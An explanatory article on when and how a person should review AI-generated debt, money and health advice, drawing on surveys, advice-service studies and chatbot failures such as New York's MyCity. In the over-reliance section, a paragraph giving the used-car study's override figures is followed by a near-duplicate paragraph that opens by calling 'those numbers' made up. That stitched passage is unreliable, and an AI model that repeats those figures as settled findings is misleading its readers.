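# Human safety nets in AI-assisted advice: when a person needs to step in, and how to arrange it

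## What a human safety net in AI-assisted advice is

A human safety net is the set of arrangements that let a person check, change, stop or take over advice from an AI system. AI-assisted advice is guidance on a particular person's situation that an AI system produces, wholly or in part. The system may be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, or a tool that a bank, clinic or charity has built for its own clients. The reviewer is the person who checks the advice or takes over the case, such as a debt adviser, a nurse or a call-centre worker.

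Many people already ask AI systems personal questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In it, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, including getting health information they are uncomfortable talking about (18%) and help deciding whether to go to a doctor (15%). People in this last group consult a chatbot before any human, and the chatbot affects whether they reach one.

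Money questions are less common. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, commissioned a survey of 5,026 adults in April 2026. According to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 16% use AI for at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing a pension. Nearly half of the few respondents who had looked for debt advice in the previous year used AI to help. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the same regulator, notes that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, so for most people the realistic alternative to a chatbot is probably a search engine or a relative.

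### Advice, information and one tenant

Unlike information, advice depends on who is asking. For example, a landlord must give every tenant with the same kind of tenancy the same notice before going to court over unpaid rent, but whether a particular tenant should pay the rent or the credit card this month depends on that tenant's circumstances.

Regulators make a similar distinction, but base it on the tool. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* notes that the FCA does not regulate general-purpose AI tools, but that a tool a firm deploys specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Users pay little attention to this distinction. Among people in the FCA survey who use AI for personal finance tasks, 72% ask it to summarise or explain things, and 61% ask it to suggest what they should do, based on information they provide. The second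 group is getting advice in the ordinary sense of the word, regardless of how the law classifies it.

In an invented example, a tenant with card debts asks a chatbot whether to skip this month's rent. The tenant mentions in passing that they have not been sleeping and have nobody to talk to.

A decent chatbot will quite likely give the correct answer to the question, which is to pay the rent first. A tenant who falls behind on rent can lose their home, whereas missed card payments usually lead to charges and a damaged credit record long before anything worse.

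The answer is still narrow. Wrekin's *Money Matters*, a housing association's guidance to its tenants, lists income, household bills, debts, benefits and any other pressures as things a qualified debt adviser would look at. Almost any of these could change the advice. The tenant may have a right to a benefit that would cover the gap. The card companies might accept lower payments for a few months. If the rent is already two months behind, skipping another month is far more dangerous than the message suggests. If the tenant's employer has cut their hours, paying this month only postpones the problem.

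The person also mentioned not sleeping, though they didn't ask about it. This may be ordinary worry about money or a sign of something much worse, and somebody has to ask because one sentence isn't enough to tell which. Even ordinary worry affects what to suggest about the debts, because "ring each of your lenders and negotiate" is poor advice for an exhausted person who is handling all of this alone.

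### The five jobs of advice

An adviser who met this tenant in an office would do five jobs, probably without separating them: gather the facts, work out the answer, judge what suits this person, explain it, and take responsibility for the advice afterwards. Software may do one of these jobs well and another badly, so asking whether AI is good at giving advice is more helpful when the question specifies the job.

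The tenant's case could first go wrong at the fact-gathering stage. A human adviser has a list of things to ask about. A chatbot can ask questions too, but a user who wants a quick yes or no can usually get one, and the advice is then based on whatever the user happened to type. In a March 2026 study, researchers at MIT Sloan and Stanford simulated what happens when people follow a chatbot's financial advice for years. According to RinggitPlus' *Should You Trust ChatGPT With Your Money?*, the advice was better than expected, but its quality depended heavily on how the user asked. People in trouble often don't know which facts matter, so this limit is more serious for the tenant than for a confident saver.

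Working out the answer means applying rules and arithmetic to the facts. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* reports that chatbot recommendations were in line with traditional financial planning advice, but that different chatbots gave inconsistent recommendations and the answers showed demographic bias. A user who sees only one answer from one chatbot can't notice either problem.

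Judging what suits a particular person is a separate job, because a plan can be wrong for them even when the calculation is sound. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, an article by a finance professor, gives the hypothetical example of a retired woman of 63 who asks a chatbot when to start drawing her US state pension. The answer is calm, well organised and clearly reasoned, but it may not account for her spouse, who is younger and in poor health, and that can reverse the right choice. The example resembles what front-line advisers describe. Citizens Advice, a charity that gives regulated debt advice in the UK, wrote in its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* that the chatbot advice its advisers see lacks nuance and sometimes cites fictional cases.

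Users rate the software highest at conveying the answer. In the FCA survey, 75% of people who have used AI trust it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trust it to avoid giving misleading information. These figures reflect opinions and don't directly measure how accurate the tools are, but most users seem to know that a clear explanation can still be wrong.

Advisers at Citizens Advice report that some clients refuse to believe them when their advice conflicts with a chatbot's, and that others have already acted on bad chatbot advice and suffered for it. The charity gives no counts, so these reports don't show how common the problem is. They do suggest that wrong advice is worse when it is explained well, because people are more likely to seek a second opinion when the explanation is clumsy.

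Answering for the advice means that somebody must put things right if it causes harm. In the FCA survey, only 40% of respondents knew that a person who takes investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool has no formal route to redress if it goes wrong. People who already use AI for personal finance were no better informed, and 41% of them picked at least one protection they do not have. A reviewer can take on this fifth job only if an organisation backs them, which depends on the law as much as on design.

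Debt advice relies heavily on the jobs other than calculation. Credit Connect's *Generative AI with human oversight could transform debt advice sector* (2026) reports on a publicly funded study of the sector by the Money Advice Liaison Group and the AI firm Wyser. The study concluded that cases are so complex, and vulnerable clients so common, that self-serve AI can't be introduced without robust safeguards. Wyser presumably has an interest in seeing AI adopted, which makes the caution more persuasive.

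### Four places for a person to stand

Mills writes that firms will have to decide "where the human sits" and gives three options: approval before action, supervision while a process runs, and review by exception. For advice, it is useful to distinguish four options.

- Approval before release: a reviewer must accept or edit the advice before the user sees it. In asynchronous review, a variant, the reviewer does this later, after the AI system has finished talking with the user.
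- Live monitoring: a reviewer watches the conversation as it happens and can stop it or take over.
- Takeover by escalation: the AI system deals with the user alone until the user asks for a person, or until the case meets a rule for passing it to one.
- Audit afterwards: a reviewer examines a sample of finished conversations.

Strictly, "human in the loop" means that a person takes part in each case before the advice takes effect. Approval before release meets that definition, but escalation and audit do not. Firms use the phrase loosely for almost any of these arrangements.

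The choice makes a large difference to the tenant. With approval before release, a debt adviser reads the draft answer and can add the missing questions, provided the screen shows the tenant's whole message and not just the draft. A person monitoring the conversation live could step in when the tenant mentions sleep. Under escalation, a person steps in only if the rules can detect a sign of distress in a question about rent. An auditor might read the conversation three weeks later, if the sample includes it, but that is too late to affect whether the rent gets paid.

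Audit is still useful because it benefits other people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, where someone looks across many cases and changes the system or how people work with it. An auditor who finds ten tenants with the same unanswered remark can get the escalation rule rewritten, but a reviewer who handles one case at a time may never see the pattern. A service can combine positions to get both kinds of oversight.

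Gaube and colleagues also rank three goals the person might achieve, from least to most demanding. First, the person may take over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Second, the person may detect bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Third, the person and system together may do better than either would alone, which requires the person to step in when the system is wrong and leave good outputs unchanged. An organisation will disappoint people if it promises the third goal but staffs for the first.

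### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A reviewer can rely on AI advice too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure these failures, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. Both terms also apply to the user. The client who believes the chatbot over the debt adviser is over-relying on the chatbot if the adviser is right. A tenant who gets correct advice from a chatbot, such as "pay the rent first", and dismisses it because a machine wrote it is under-relying.

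Reliance in this sense is behaviour, and it can differ from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system and follow it anyway because they lack time or an alternative. Reviewers' answers about how much they trust the AI system are therefore weak evidence of whether they catch its mistakes.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious does not solve the problem either, because they will reject more of the bad advice but probably more of the good advice too. They need to be able to tell the two apart, and people can be surprisingly poor at this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 30.5% of its advice, and about two-thirds of the advice they overrode (20.8% of all advice) was correct.

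Those numbers are made up, but people can be poor at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. The system assessed each car separately from its photographs and its specifications, and some participants saw both assessments as well as the overall advice. Seeing the two assessments agree made participants follow the advice more often, although the system was no more likely to be right in those cases. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them did not change what participants decided.

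The study was about used cars, not debts, and its participants were not professional car dealers. Relying on novices is a general weakness of the research, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined did so. A trained debt adviser should do better on debt questions than a member of the public does on car prices, but we don't know how much better. Mishra and colleagues cite a broader analysis of 106 experiments, in which humans and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

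Merely having an ineffective reviewer can also do harm. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Mills says human oversight "is not a simple safeguard", because reviewers may be overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. Users may also take more risks with advice that a person has supposedly checked.

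The central question is therefore when adding a person improves the outcome and when it only reassures people. The answer depends partly on what the result is compared with. The standard in the 106 experiments was strict: the better of the human alone and the AI alone. A safety net could fall short of that and still be worth having. Few people with card debts have a good adviser to call, so for the tenant the relevant comparison is usually with the chatbot alone. A hurried reviewer who asks one question about the missing sleep might easily improve on the chatbot's advice. But if the same reviewer overruled sound advice about the rent, the tenant would be worse off than with no review.

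## Finding out what users want a person for

The tenant with card debts might want a person for at least four reasons. They may want reassurance, because "pay the rent first" is a clear answer but the rest of the month is still frightening. They may worry that the chatbot has made a mistake nobody has caught. They may want somebody who will answer for the advice if it goes wrong. Or they may want to be understood, which here would mean that someone notices the remark about not sleeping.

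A service needs to know which of these its users want, because a reviewer can satisfy one wish and do nothing for the others. A debt adviser who corrects draft answers in a back office fixes mistakes, but the tenant never meets the adviser and probably gets little comfort. Someone kind on the phone may comfort the tenant without checking any of the advice.

### Surveys of preference

Many people want a person's help with money questions, though surveys rarely establish why. According to Advisorpedia's *Getting Financial Advice in the Age of AI*, 52% of Americans surveyed by the research firm Logica preferred to talk with a human for financial advice, and 10% would choose an AI tool alone. Nearly half wanted a human adviser when looking at their whole financial picture (48%) or planning for retirement (47%).

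Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* cites a 2026 report by the bank TD in which more than half of respondents used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier. A change in the question or the sample may explain part of that rise, and the new figure is far above the FCA's 16% for the UK. People can also use a chatbot while preferring a person, as someone who can't afford an adviser may do.

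Some companies that sponsor surveys on this question have an interest in the answer. *How Financial Advisors Can Win in the Age of the AI Advisor* (2026), a guest article in Advisor Perspectives, cites a survey by Pearl.com, which sells access to human experts. In it, 19% of Americans said they had lost more than $100 by following bad AI advice, while 27% believed AI could give them all the financial guidance they would ever need. Without a comparable figure for advice from humans, it is hard to know whether 19% is high.

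The Pension Research Council's *The Future of Financial Advice* reports that clients particularly value an adviser's ability to explain complex ideas and to keep high ethical standards, and that many need emotional support as they age. But people don't always know why they want something, so it helps to look at what they do when the human part of a service changes and the rest stays the same. Two good studies take this approach, both about investments.

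### A hybrid adviser with the same software for everyone

A hybrid adviser is a service in which software does the technical work and a human adviser deals with the client. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, studied a large one in the US, using data from 2014 to 2018. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, identifies the service as Vanguard's Personal Advisor Services. Greig works at Vanguard, so the research was not independent of the company.

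New clients gave their age, income, investment horizon and preferences, and an algorithm turned these into a financial plan and a portfolio. The client then had to book a call with a human adviser, who explained the plan, completed the sign-up and remained available for questions, including ones about tax and debt. The adviser did not choose the investments.

Which adviser a client got depended on who was free at a time that suited the client, and on how many clients each adviser already had. Nobody matched nervous clients with soothing advisers. This near-random assignment helps separate the advisers' effect from the software's. Similar clients used the same software but dealt with different advisers, so if they later behaved differently, the advisers are the likely cause. Greig and colleagues checked whether the groups looked alike before sign-up and found small differences, for example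 in average age (64.5 against 65.7). Adjusting for these hardly changed the results.

The researchers judged advisers by how many clients stayed with the service. For each client, they counted only the adviser's *other* clients, so that the client's own decision could not affect the score. They split the advisers at the median into high-retention and low-retention groups. Every client had access to a person, so the study compares better and worse advisers, where "better" means only that the adviser kept more clients. It can't show what a person adds to software alone.

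Which adviser clients had made no significant difference to their portfolios or returns, but it clearly affected whether they stayed. After three years, 90.6% of clients with a high-retention adviser were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of those with a low-retention adviser. Over the whole period, the quit rate was about 25% lower for clients with a high-retention adviser.

The gap widened after losses. Among clients whose average return since joining was positive, 0.33% quit each month with a high-retention adviser and 0.44% with a low-retention one. Among those whose average return was negative, the rates were 0.43% and 0.62%. These monthly rates are low, but the study covered almost 50,000 clients.

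Greig and colleagues also looked at meeting logs. High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, against 115 for low-retention advisers, and the difference came from meetings the adviser had scheduled. Low-retention advisers had more contact with their clients when markets fell, which the researchers interpret as reassurance that came too late. That is plausible, but the study didn't randomly assign advisers to call more often, so anxious clients may have caused the extra contact. If the interpretation is right, a safety net that brings in a person only once the user is upset may also act too late.

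To estimate what the adviser was worth to clients, the authors modeled the decision to quit. In the model, the client doesn't know how good the software is and learns from each month's return. Two things keep the client enrolled: the belief that the software will earn more than the client could alone, and a continuing benefit unrelated to returns, such as help with tax or a feeling that someone is looking after them. An adviser can affect both. A confident client reacts less to a bad month, so they estimated confidence from how sharply quitting rose after losses. They estimated the continuing benefit mainly from the overall level of quitting.

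Clients with a high-retention adviser started out as confident as if they had already seen about 20 years of performance data, compared with about 12 years for clients with a low-retention adviser. In the model, a client whose confidence is worth *n* months of data gives the next month's return a weight of 1/(*n* + 1) when revising their opinion of the software. The weight is roughly 0.4% for the more confident client and 0.7% for the less confident one. One bad month gives neither much reason to panic, but the less confident client revises their opinion by about two-thirds more.

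The continuing benefit was also larger, equivalent to an extra return of 0.3% a year, which is roughly the fee for the service. A client with a low-retention adviser would need a one-off payment of 9.6% of their initial wealth to be as well off as with a high-retention adviser. Raising only the continuing benefit would be worth 8.9% of initial wealth, compared with 0.4% for raising only the client's confidence.

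The 9.6% figure is much less certain than the effect on who stayed. The model estimates what clients value from whether they stay, so a merely persuasive adviser would score as well as a useful one. It also counts every extra month of enrolment as a gain, partly because enrolled clients earned about 0.2 percentage points a month more than people who managed their own investments. People weren't assigned to those two groups at random, so the software may not explain the whole difference.

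Greig and colleagues also write in their introduction that the adviser matters more for newer clients, which would fit the idea that advisers help people learn about the software. This is inconsistent with their estimates, which show that a high-retention adviser did more to prevent quitting after a recent loss among longer-standing clients than among newer ones.

The study is good evidence that having a person involved helps users stick with a sound plan when it is going badly. It is weaker evidence of what that person provides. The continuing benefit could be relief from distrust of automation, pleasure in the relationship, or useful help with a tax return.

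The clients were also very different from the tenant, with an average age of 64 and an average of about $758,000 in the service. The software predated modern chatbots and could produce a portfolio but couldn't discuss it. By contrast, MIT Sloan reports that the simulated lifetimes mentioned earlier used ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to answer questions people had written in their own words. A chatbot that can explain a falling market at midnight might provide some of the reassurance that Vanguard's clients could get only from a person.

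### The savings-bank experiment

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested motives more directly by changing what customers knew about the source of their advice. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The advice on each loan was a recommendation to invest or not and a rating of the risk that the borrower would default.

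The bank's own staff helped produce the advice. In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw an AI model's risk ratings, and then assessed the same loans again. The bankers had the final say, and after seeing the ratings they agreed with the model's recommendation only 70% of the time. Their final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

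In the second stage, researchers approached 137 customers in two branches and analysed the answers of 130. Each customer had €100 to invest, or not, in each of ten loans. They decided once without advice and once with it, and a lottery turned one decision into real money for at least a tenth of participants. The advice carried one of three labels:

- an AI (45 customers)
- a banker working with an AI (42 customers)
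- a banker (43 customers).

The advice labelled "a banker" was really the joint advice of banker and AI, with no mention of the AI.

On the four loans where the AI alone and a banker working with an AI gave identical advice, customers followed it 68.3% of the time when the label named only the AI and 79.2% when it named both. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement made customers 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice. The increase was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, though the latter was not statistically significant.

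Customers followed advice from a banker and an AI together slightly less than advice from "a banker", though again the difference was not significant. This result doesn't support the explanation that customers expected the two to catch each other's mistakes, because they should then have followed the pair's advice more.

Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment in 2024 to explore the reasons. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 87. This time everyone received the same advice and read that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed it in 71% of decisions when a banker was involved and 65% when only an AI was. After adjustment, the difference was about 7 percentage points.

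Emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on an adviser, helped explain the gap. A banker's involvement raised emotional trust among people who were unsure of their own decisions, and those with more emotional trust followed the advice more often. Beliefs about accuracy didn't explain the gap, since participants expected a banker to be right less than 70% of the time.

This is the most direct evidence on motives, but it is limited. The researchers tested five possible explanations on 87 people and found clear support only for emotional trust. They asked about trust after participants had decided, so some people may have reported feeling comfortable with an adviser because they had just followed the advice. There is stronger evidence that people follow advice more when a banker is involved, because that result appeared in both experiments.

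### A person also makes bad advice more persuasive

The bank's customers benefited from the extra persuasion because the advice was fairly good. Seven of the ten recommendations were right, whether they came from the AI alone or from the banker working with it. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved. This estimate is rough because a few very low payoffs can have a large effect on the statistical method used.

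If people follow a banker's advice because doing so feels comfortable, they will presumably feel just as comfortable when the advice is wrong. Yang and colleagues warn about this but didn't test it with deliberately bad advice.

The risk depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a reviewer's involvement makes users 15 percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. If 70 of 100 answers are right, users follow about ten more right answers and four or five more wrong ones. If only 40 are right, they follow six more right answers and nine more wrong ones.

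The reviewer's involvement makes users more likely to follow an answer. If following a right answer helps as much as following a wrong one harms, this added persuasion does more harm than good when fewer than half of the answers are right. But the harm and benefit are often unequal. If following a wrong answer does three times as much harm as following a right one does good, more than 75% of the answers have to be right before the persuasion helps.

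Human advisers don't necessarily give better advice, either. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared the portfolios that professional advisers and AI models recommended for hypothetical clients. The human advisers strongly tended to recommend portfolios like their own, although older and more experienced advisers did so less. A client who feels comforted by such an adviser may therefore be buying a portfolio that reflects the adviser's preferences.

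When a service tells users "an adviser has checked this", any mistake the adviser missed does more damage. Before advertising the check, the service should have some evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes.

### Mistakes, responsibility and being understood

The online participants in the bank experiment all read that their adviser was right about 70% of the time, so they had much less reason to worry that one kind of adviser was worse. The experiment shows that people respond to a human even when the advice is equally good. It doesn't show how they respond when they think the quality differs, so it isn't evidence that users don't care about accuracy.

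Accuracy seems to matter when people choose an adviser. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So of MIT and two researchers at the University of Chicago. Participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI advisers, but shifted towards the AI when the researchers presented it as more skilled. This suggests that showing users good evidence that the AI is more accurate could help reveal why they want a person. The evidence should change the minds of those who want accuracy, but probably not of those who want comfort.

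People may also fear a rare, ruinous mistake more than slightly worse results on average. The bank experiment couldn't test this, because losing €100 of a researcher's money is much less serious than losing a home.

There is less evidence on whether users want a person who will answer for the advice. Yang and colleagues asked the online participants whether responsibility for their decisions lay with them, with the adviser or with both. Those with a banker involved were about 14 percentage points more likely to give the adviser some responsibility, but the sample was so small that the true difference could be anywhere from zero to about 30 points. The study therefore leaves open whether users have this motive.

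Sharing responsibility for a decision is different from being able to complain and get money back. The FCA survey showed that many people don't realise they lack this protection with a general-purpose AI tool. They therefore have no reason to ask for an accountable person, and a service that counts such requests will probably underestimate how much its users would care if they knew.

People who want to be understood don't always choose a human. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) covers three studies in which participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. Those who chose a human expected better emotional support, better advice and more confidentiality from a human than from an AI. Those who chose an AI expected roughly equal support from both, but thought the AI would give better advice, be more confidential and judge them less. Experiments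 on empathy are needed to see whether these beliefs are right, but the beliefs suggest that a single rule, such as "emotional cases go to a person", would go against what some users want.

### People who would rather have a machine

Shame is the best-documented reason for avoiding a person, and one of So's experiments used a case very similar to the tenant's. The researchers asked 965 people to imagine a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some imagined a cause beyond their control, such as unavoidable medical bills, and others imagined an embarrassing one, such as frivolous spending. Most people preferred to explain the problem to a human, except when the cause was embarrassing.

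A second experiment, with 744 people, varied both how embarrassing the problem was and how skilled the advisers seemed. People could choose the AI either because the problem was embarrassing enough or because the AI seemed skilled enough. Those problems were imagined, but in a third experiment participants described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own. They justified their behaviour 33% of the time when writing to a human and 15% when writing to an AI. A human reviewer who needs the facts may therefore also get more self-justification than an AI would.

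Interviews in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) support this. One participant said they felt embarrassed asking people for help, as if it created a debt. Others found that friends and relatives supported them unconditionally on relationship questions, which discouraged them from questioning their own judgement.

Health research finds something similar. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) studied users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Users who named shame or stigma as a barrier to getting help found Ash more helpful, but only if they had been in therapy before. Some users complained that it lacked human connection or didn't challenge them enough. In *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025), health professionals in Latin America expected patients to be more honest with a chatbot than with a doctor, partly because family members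 are sometimes in the room. Patients might not behave as the professionals expect.

Other people choose a machine because of cost or opening hours. In So's experiments, most people were willing to pay more for a human adviser when the human and the machine seemed equally competent, though some people may not be able to afford one. Baeckström and Matkovskyy describe financial advice as costly and skewed towards the wealthy. Even among Vanguard's well-off clients, those who left a high-retention adviser were more likely than other leavers to mention costs and performance.

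In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one user of an AI companion contrasted being able to talk to it for hours with seeing a therapist for an hour every other week. Some users of Ash valued it because it was available immediately when they had few alternatives.

These motives have different consequences for a safety net. A user who chose the chatbot because it was free and open at midnight would probably welcome a person on the same terms, but one who chose it out of shame may leave if a person appears. Vereckey reports So's warning that AI loses its appeal if people worry that a human will eventually see what they have disclosed.

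Human review could make some users less candid. The notice "an adviser may read this conversation" might reassure one tenant but lead another to leave out the gambling that caused the debts. We don't know how many people would hold back, because So's experiments didn't test such a notice. Hiding the reviewer is not acceptable, and So stressed that companies must be open about how they use such information. It would be better to tell users exactly who reads what and, as So suggests, let them choose between a human and an AI for sensitive matters.

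### How a service can learn its own users' reasons

The easiest method is to ask users, when they request a person, what they want that person to do. A yes to "Would you like to speak to an adviser?" doesn't explain why they want one. A debt service could instead offer four choices: check this answer for mistakes, talk it through with me, tell me who is responsible if it's wrong, or listen to something the chatbot hasn't understood. It should let users pick more than one. It should also ask a sample of users who *didn't* request a person, and give them the option "I'd rather nobody read this", because otherwise it will never hear from those who are ashamed.

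People's answers won't always match their behaviour, so conversation records are a useful check. Someone who asks the same question three times after getting a clear answer probably wants reassurance. Someone who disputes a particular figure is more likely to be worried about a mistake, and a request for written confirmation or a name suggests that the user wants someone to be responsible for the answer. Someone who describes their circumstances at length without being asked may not feel understood. These interpretations are guesses until somebody checks them with a few of the users.

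Services that already employ people can copy parts of the Vanguard study. Many call centres pass each caller to whoever is free, which is close to random assignment unless they send harder cases to particular staff. A service can compare what happens to similar users who reached different reviewers. If one reviewer's users stick with the same sound repayment plans more often than other reviewers' users do, something about that reviewer's manner or timing probably matters, and the service may be able to tell what from the call records.

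Exit interviews also help. Greig and colleagues had responses from more than 95% of the clients who left, covering 43 distinct reasons for leaving other than death. Clients who left advisers with low retention rates were more likely to disagree with the investment approach or to want to manage their own money. That suggests their advisers had failed to explain the service, a problem that needs a different remedy from a complaint about fees.

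The most informative method is a randomised trial of different kinds of help. One group of users might see how often the service's answers have proved correct, and another might get a written statement of who is responsible and how to complain. A third could get a short call after the answer, and a fourth a call beforehand in which the adviser asks about their circumstances. If evidence of accuracy satisfies most people who would otherwise ask for a person, their main reason for asking was probably fear of mistakes. If only the calls satisfy them, their main reason was probably something else. Everything the service promises must be true, and anyone who seems to be at risk should be able to talk to a person, whichever group they are in.

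Such a trial needs more people than a small service might expect. If each user made one decision, it would need about 250 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one at the savings bank (68% against 79%). Yang and colleagues used far fewer, partly because every customer made decisions about ten loans.

The service can use the same approach to measure the effect of shame, by randomly assigning users different but equally truthful explanations of who can read the conversation. In a study by So and co-authors, independent reviewers scored how directly people admitted the cause of their embarrassment and how much detail they gave. A debt service could score consenting users' conversations the same way and check whether they mentioned facts that change the advice, such as rent arrears or a second loan.

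In all of these comparisons, the service should record whether the advice was right, as well as whether users liked it, followed it or kept using the service. A reviewer who is good at calming people will do well on the other measures even when the advice is bad.

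## Deciding which questions need human judgement

A user can be happy with a chatbot's answer and still need a person, because the answer may be wrong in a way they can't see. The tenant with card debts might read "pay the rent first" and leave without learning about a benefit that would have covered the gap. So a service needs to know where its advice fails without a person, whether or not users ask for one.

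Most of the good evidence on this is medical, because researchers can compare a chatbot's answer with a diagnosis or the views of a panel of doctors. The chatbot failures found in medicine have close equivalents in advice about money and housing.

### The fact nobody asked for

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised study of how the public uses chatbots for medical advice. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, they wrote scenarios covering ten conditions and asked almost 1,300 volunteers to say what was wrong and what to do about it. Some volunteers used one of three models (GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3), and the rest used whatever they liked, usually a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

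On their own, the models named the right condition about 95% of the time. People using those models named it less than 35% of the time, compared with over 40% for people who mostly used search engines. The models alone chose the right next step, such as calling a doctor, in about 56% of cases, and people using them did so in about 44%. Better communication would not have fixed everything, because the models often recommended the wrong level of care even when given the whole scenario.

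Users sometimes left out important details and sometimes missed what the chatbots told them. Two volunteers described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the model correctly told them to get help at once. The other called it "terrible", and the model suggested a migraine and a rest in a dark room. A nurse would probably have asked how quickly the pain started. A GP who worked on the study also writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbots often mentioned the relevant diagnosis, but users didn't always notice or remember it.

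The models were state of the art in late 2024 and are now about two years old. OpenAI responded that it has since corrected some of the problems, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Testing that claim properly would require repeating the experiment with current models and real members of the public. The closest recent work uses newer models but no real patients.

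Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four scripts in which a patient opens with a vague, misspelled message and reveals the danger later. In July 2026 they ran each script once on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions.

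One patient who thinks their vomiting is food poisoning turns out to have diabetes, to have skipped their insulin and to be breathing strangely. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. None of the three models' first replies included a question about long-term illness or regular medicines. But when the opening message was "chest hurt", all three replies began with emergency warnings and questions. The models seem to be weakest when a dangerous problem sounds ordinary, as a question about skipping the rent does.

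Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice. Premature home-care advice disappeared (0 of 12). But getting a model to ask the right question is evidently harder than getting it to ask questions at all, since in the vomiting case only one of the three models now asked about illness or medicines at the start.

Asking users for more information still helps a great deal. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a Google chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four were designed to draw out more information before settling on a diagnosis. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, accuracy was about 28% higher on average with those four. A fixed list of standard medical questions worked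 about as well as letting the model choose its own.

Given that finding, a service should first respond to missing facts by having the software ask for them. A debt chatbot, for example, could easily ask every user about arrears, income and benefits. A person needs to step in when the user can't answer, gives inconsistent answers, or has a problem that the standard questions don't cover.

### The wrong rule, and the rule that doesn't exist

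Sometimes the system has the decisive fact and still applies the wrong rule. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2023, answered questions from business owners. Shops can refuse cash in much of the United States, but New York City passed a law against it in 2020. StateScoop describes tests by two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, in which the chatbot told users that refusing cash was fine. It also got the minimum wage wrong and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. According to VICE, it told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips.

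The chatbot was on the city's website, so its users' location was easy to infer. One plausible explanation is that the model had seen far more text about the general American rule than about the local exception. Benefits and tenancy law have many exceptions like this, which depend on a person's age, immigration status, type of tenancy or move-in date.

The city kept the chatbot online after the newsrooms published their findings. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the site began telling visitors not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. The warning was a poor substitute for a safety net, because anyone able to check the legal answers would have had little need for the chatbot. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "unusable" and decided to end it, partly to save money (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC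 AI chatbot*, 2026). Building its foundations had reportedly cost almost $600,000.

MyCity mainly shows that nobody should trust a system on simple questions until someone has tested it on them. A lawyer with a list of fifty common questions could probably have found most of its mistakes in an afternoon, before the launch. A lawyer did not need to approve every answer, because a question about the minimum wage, for example, needs no judgement and anyone can look up the number.

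AI systems also invent rules and sources. A language model generates text that resembles its training data, so it can produce a case name and date in the right format whether or not the case exists. Citizens Advice reports such invented cases from its debt and consumer work. In medicine, the patient-safety organisation ECRI, cited by Science News, lists invented body parts among the errors of AI chatbots.

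Software can catch some invented cases by looking up each citation. Noticing that a real case doesn't support the claim is harder and may take someone with training. The reviewer then has to convince the client, which Citizens Advice's advisers say is difficult when a chatbot has said the opposite. Searching for the invented case with the client might work better than contradicting the chatbot. Citizens Advice worries that inaccurate chatbot advice will undermine regulated advice more widely, and has asked the FCA for clear rules on where financial firms' use of AI would be unacceptable.

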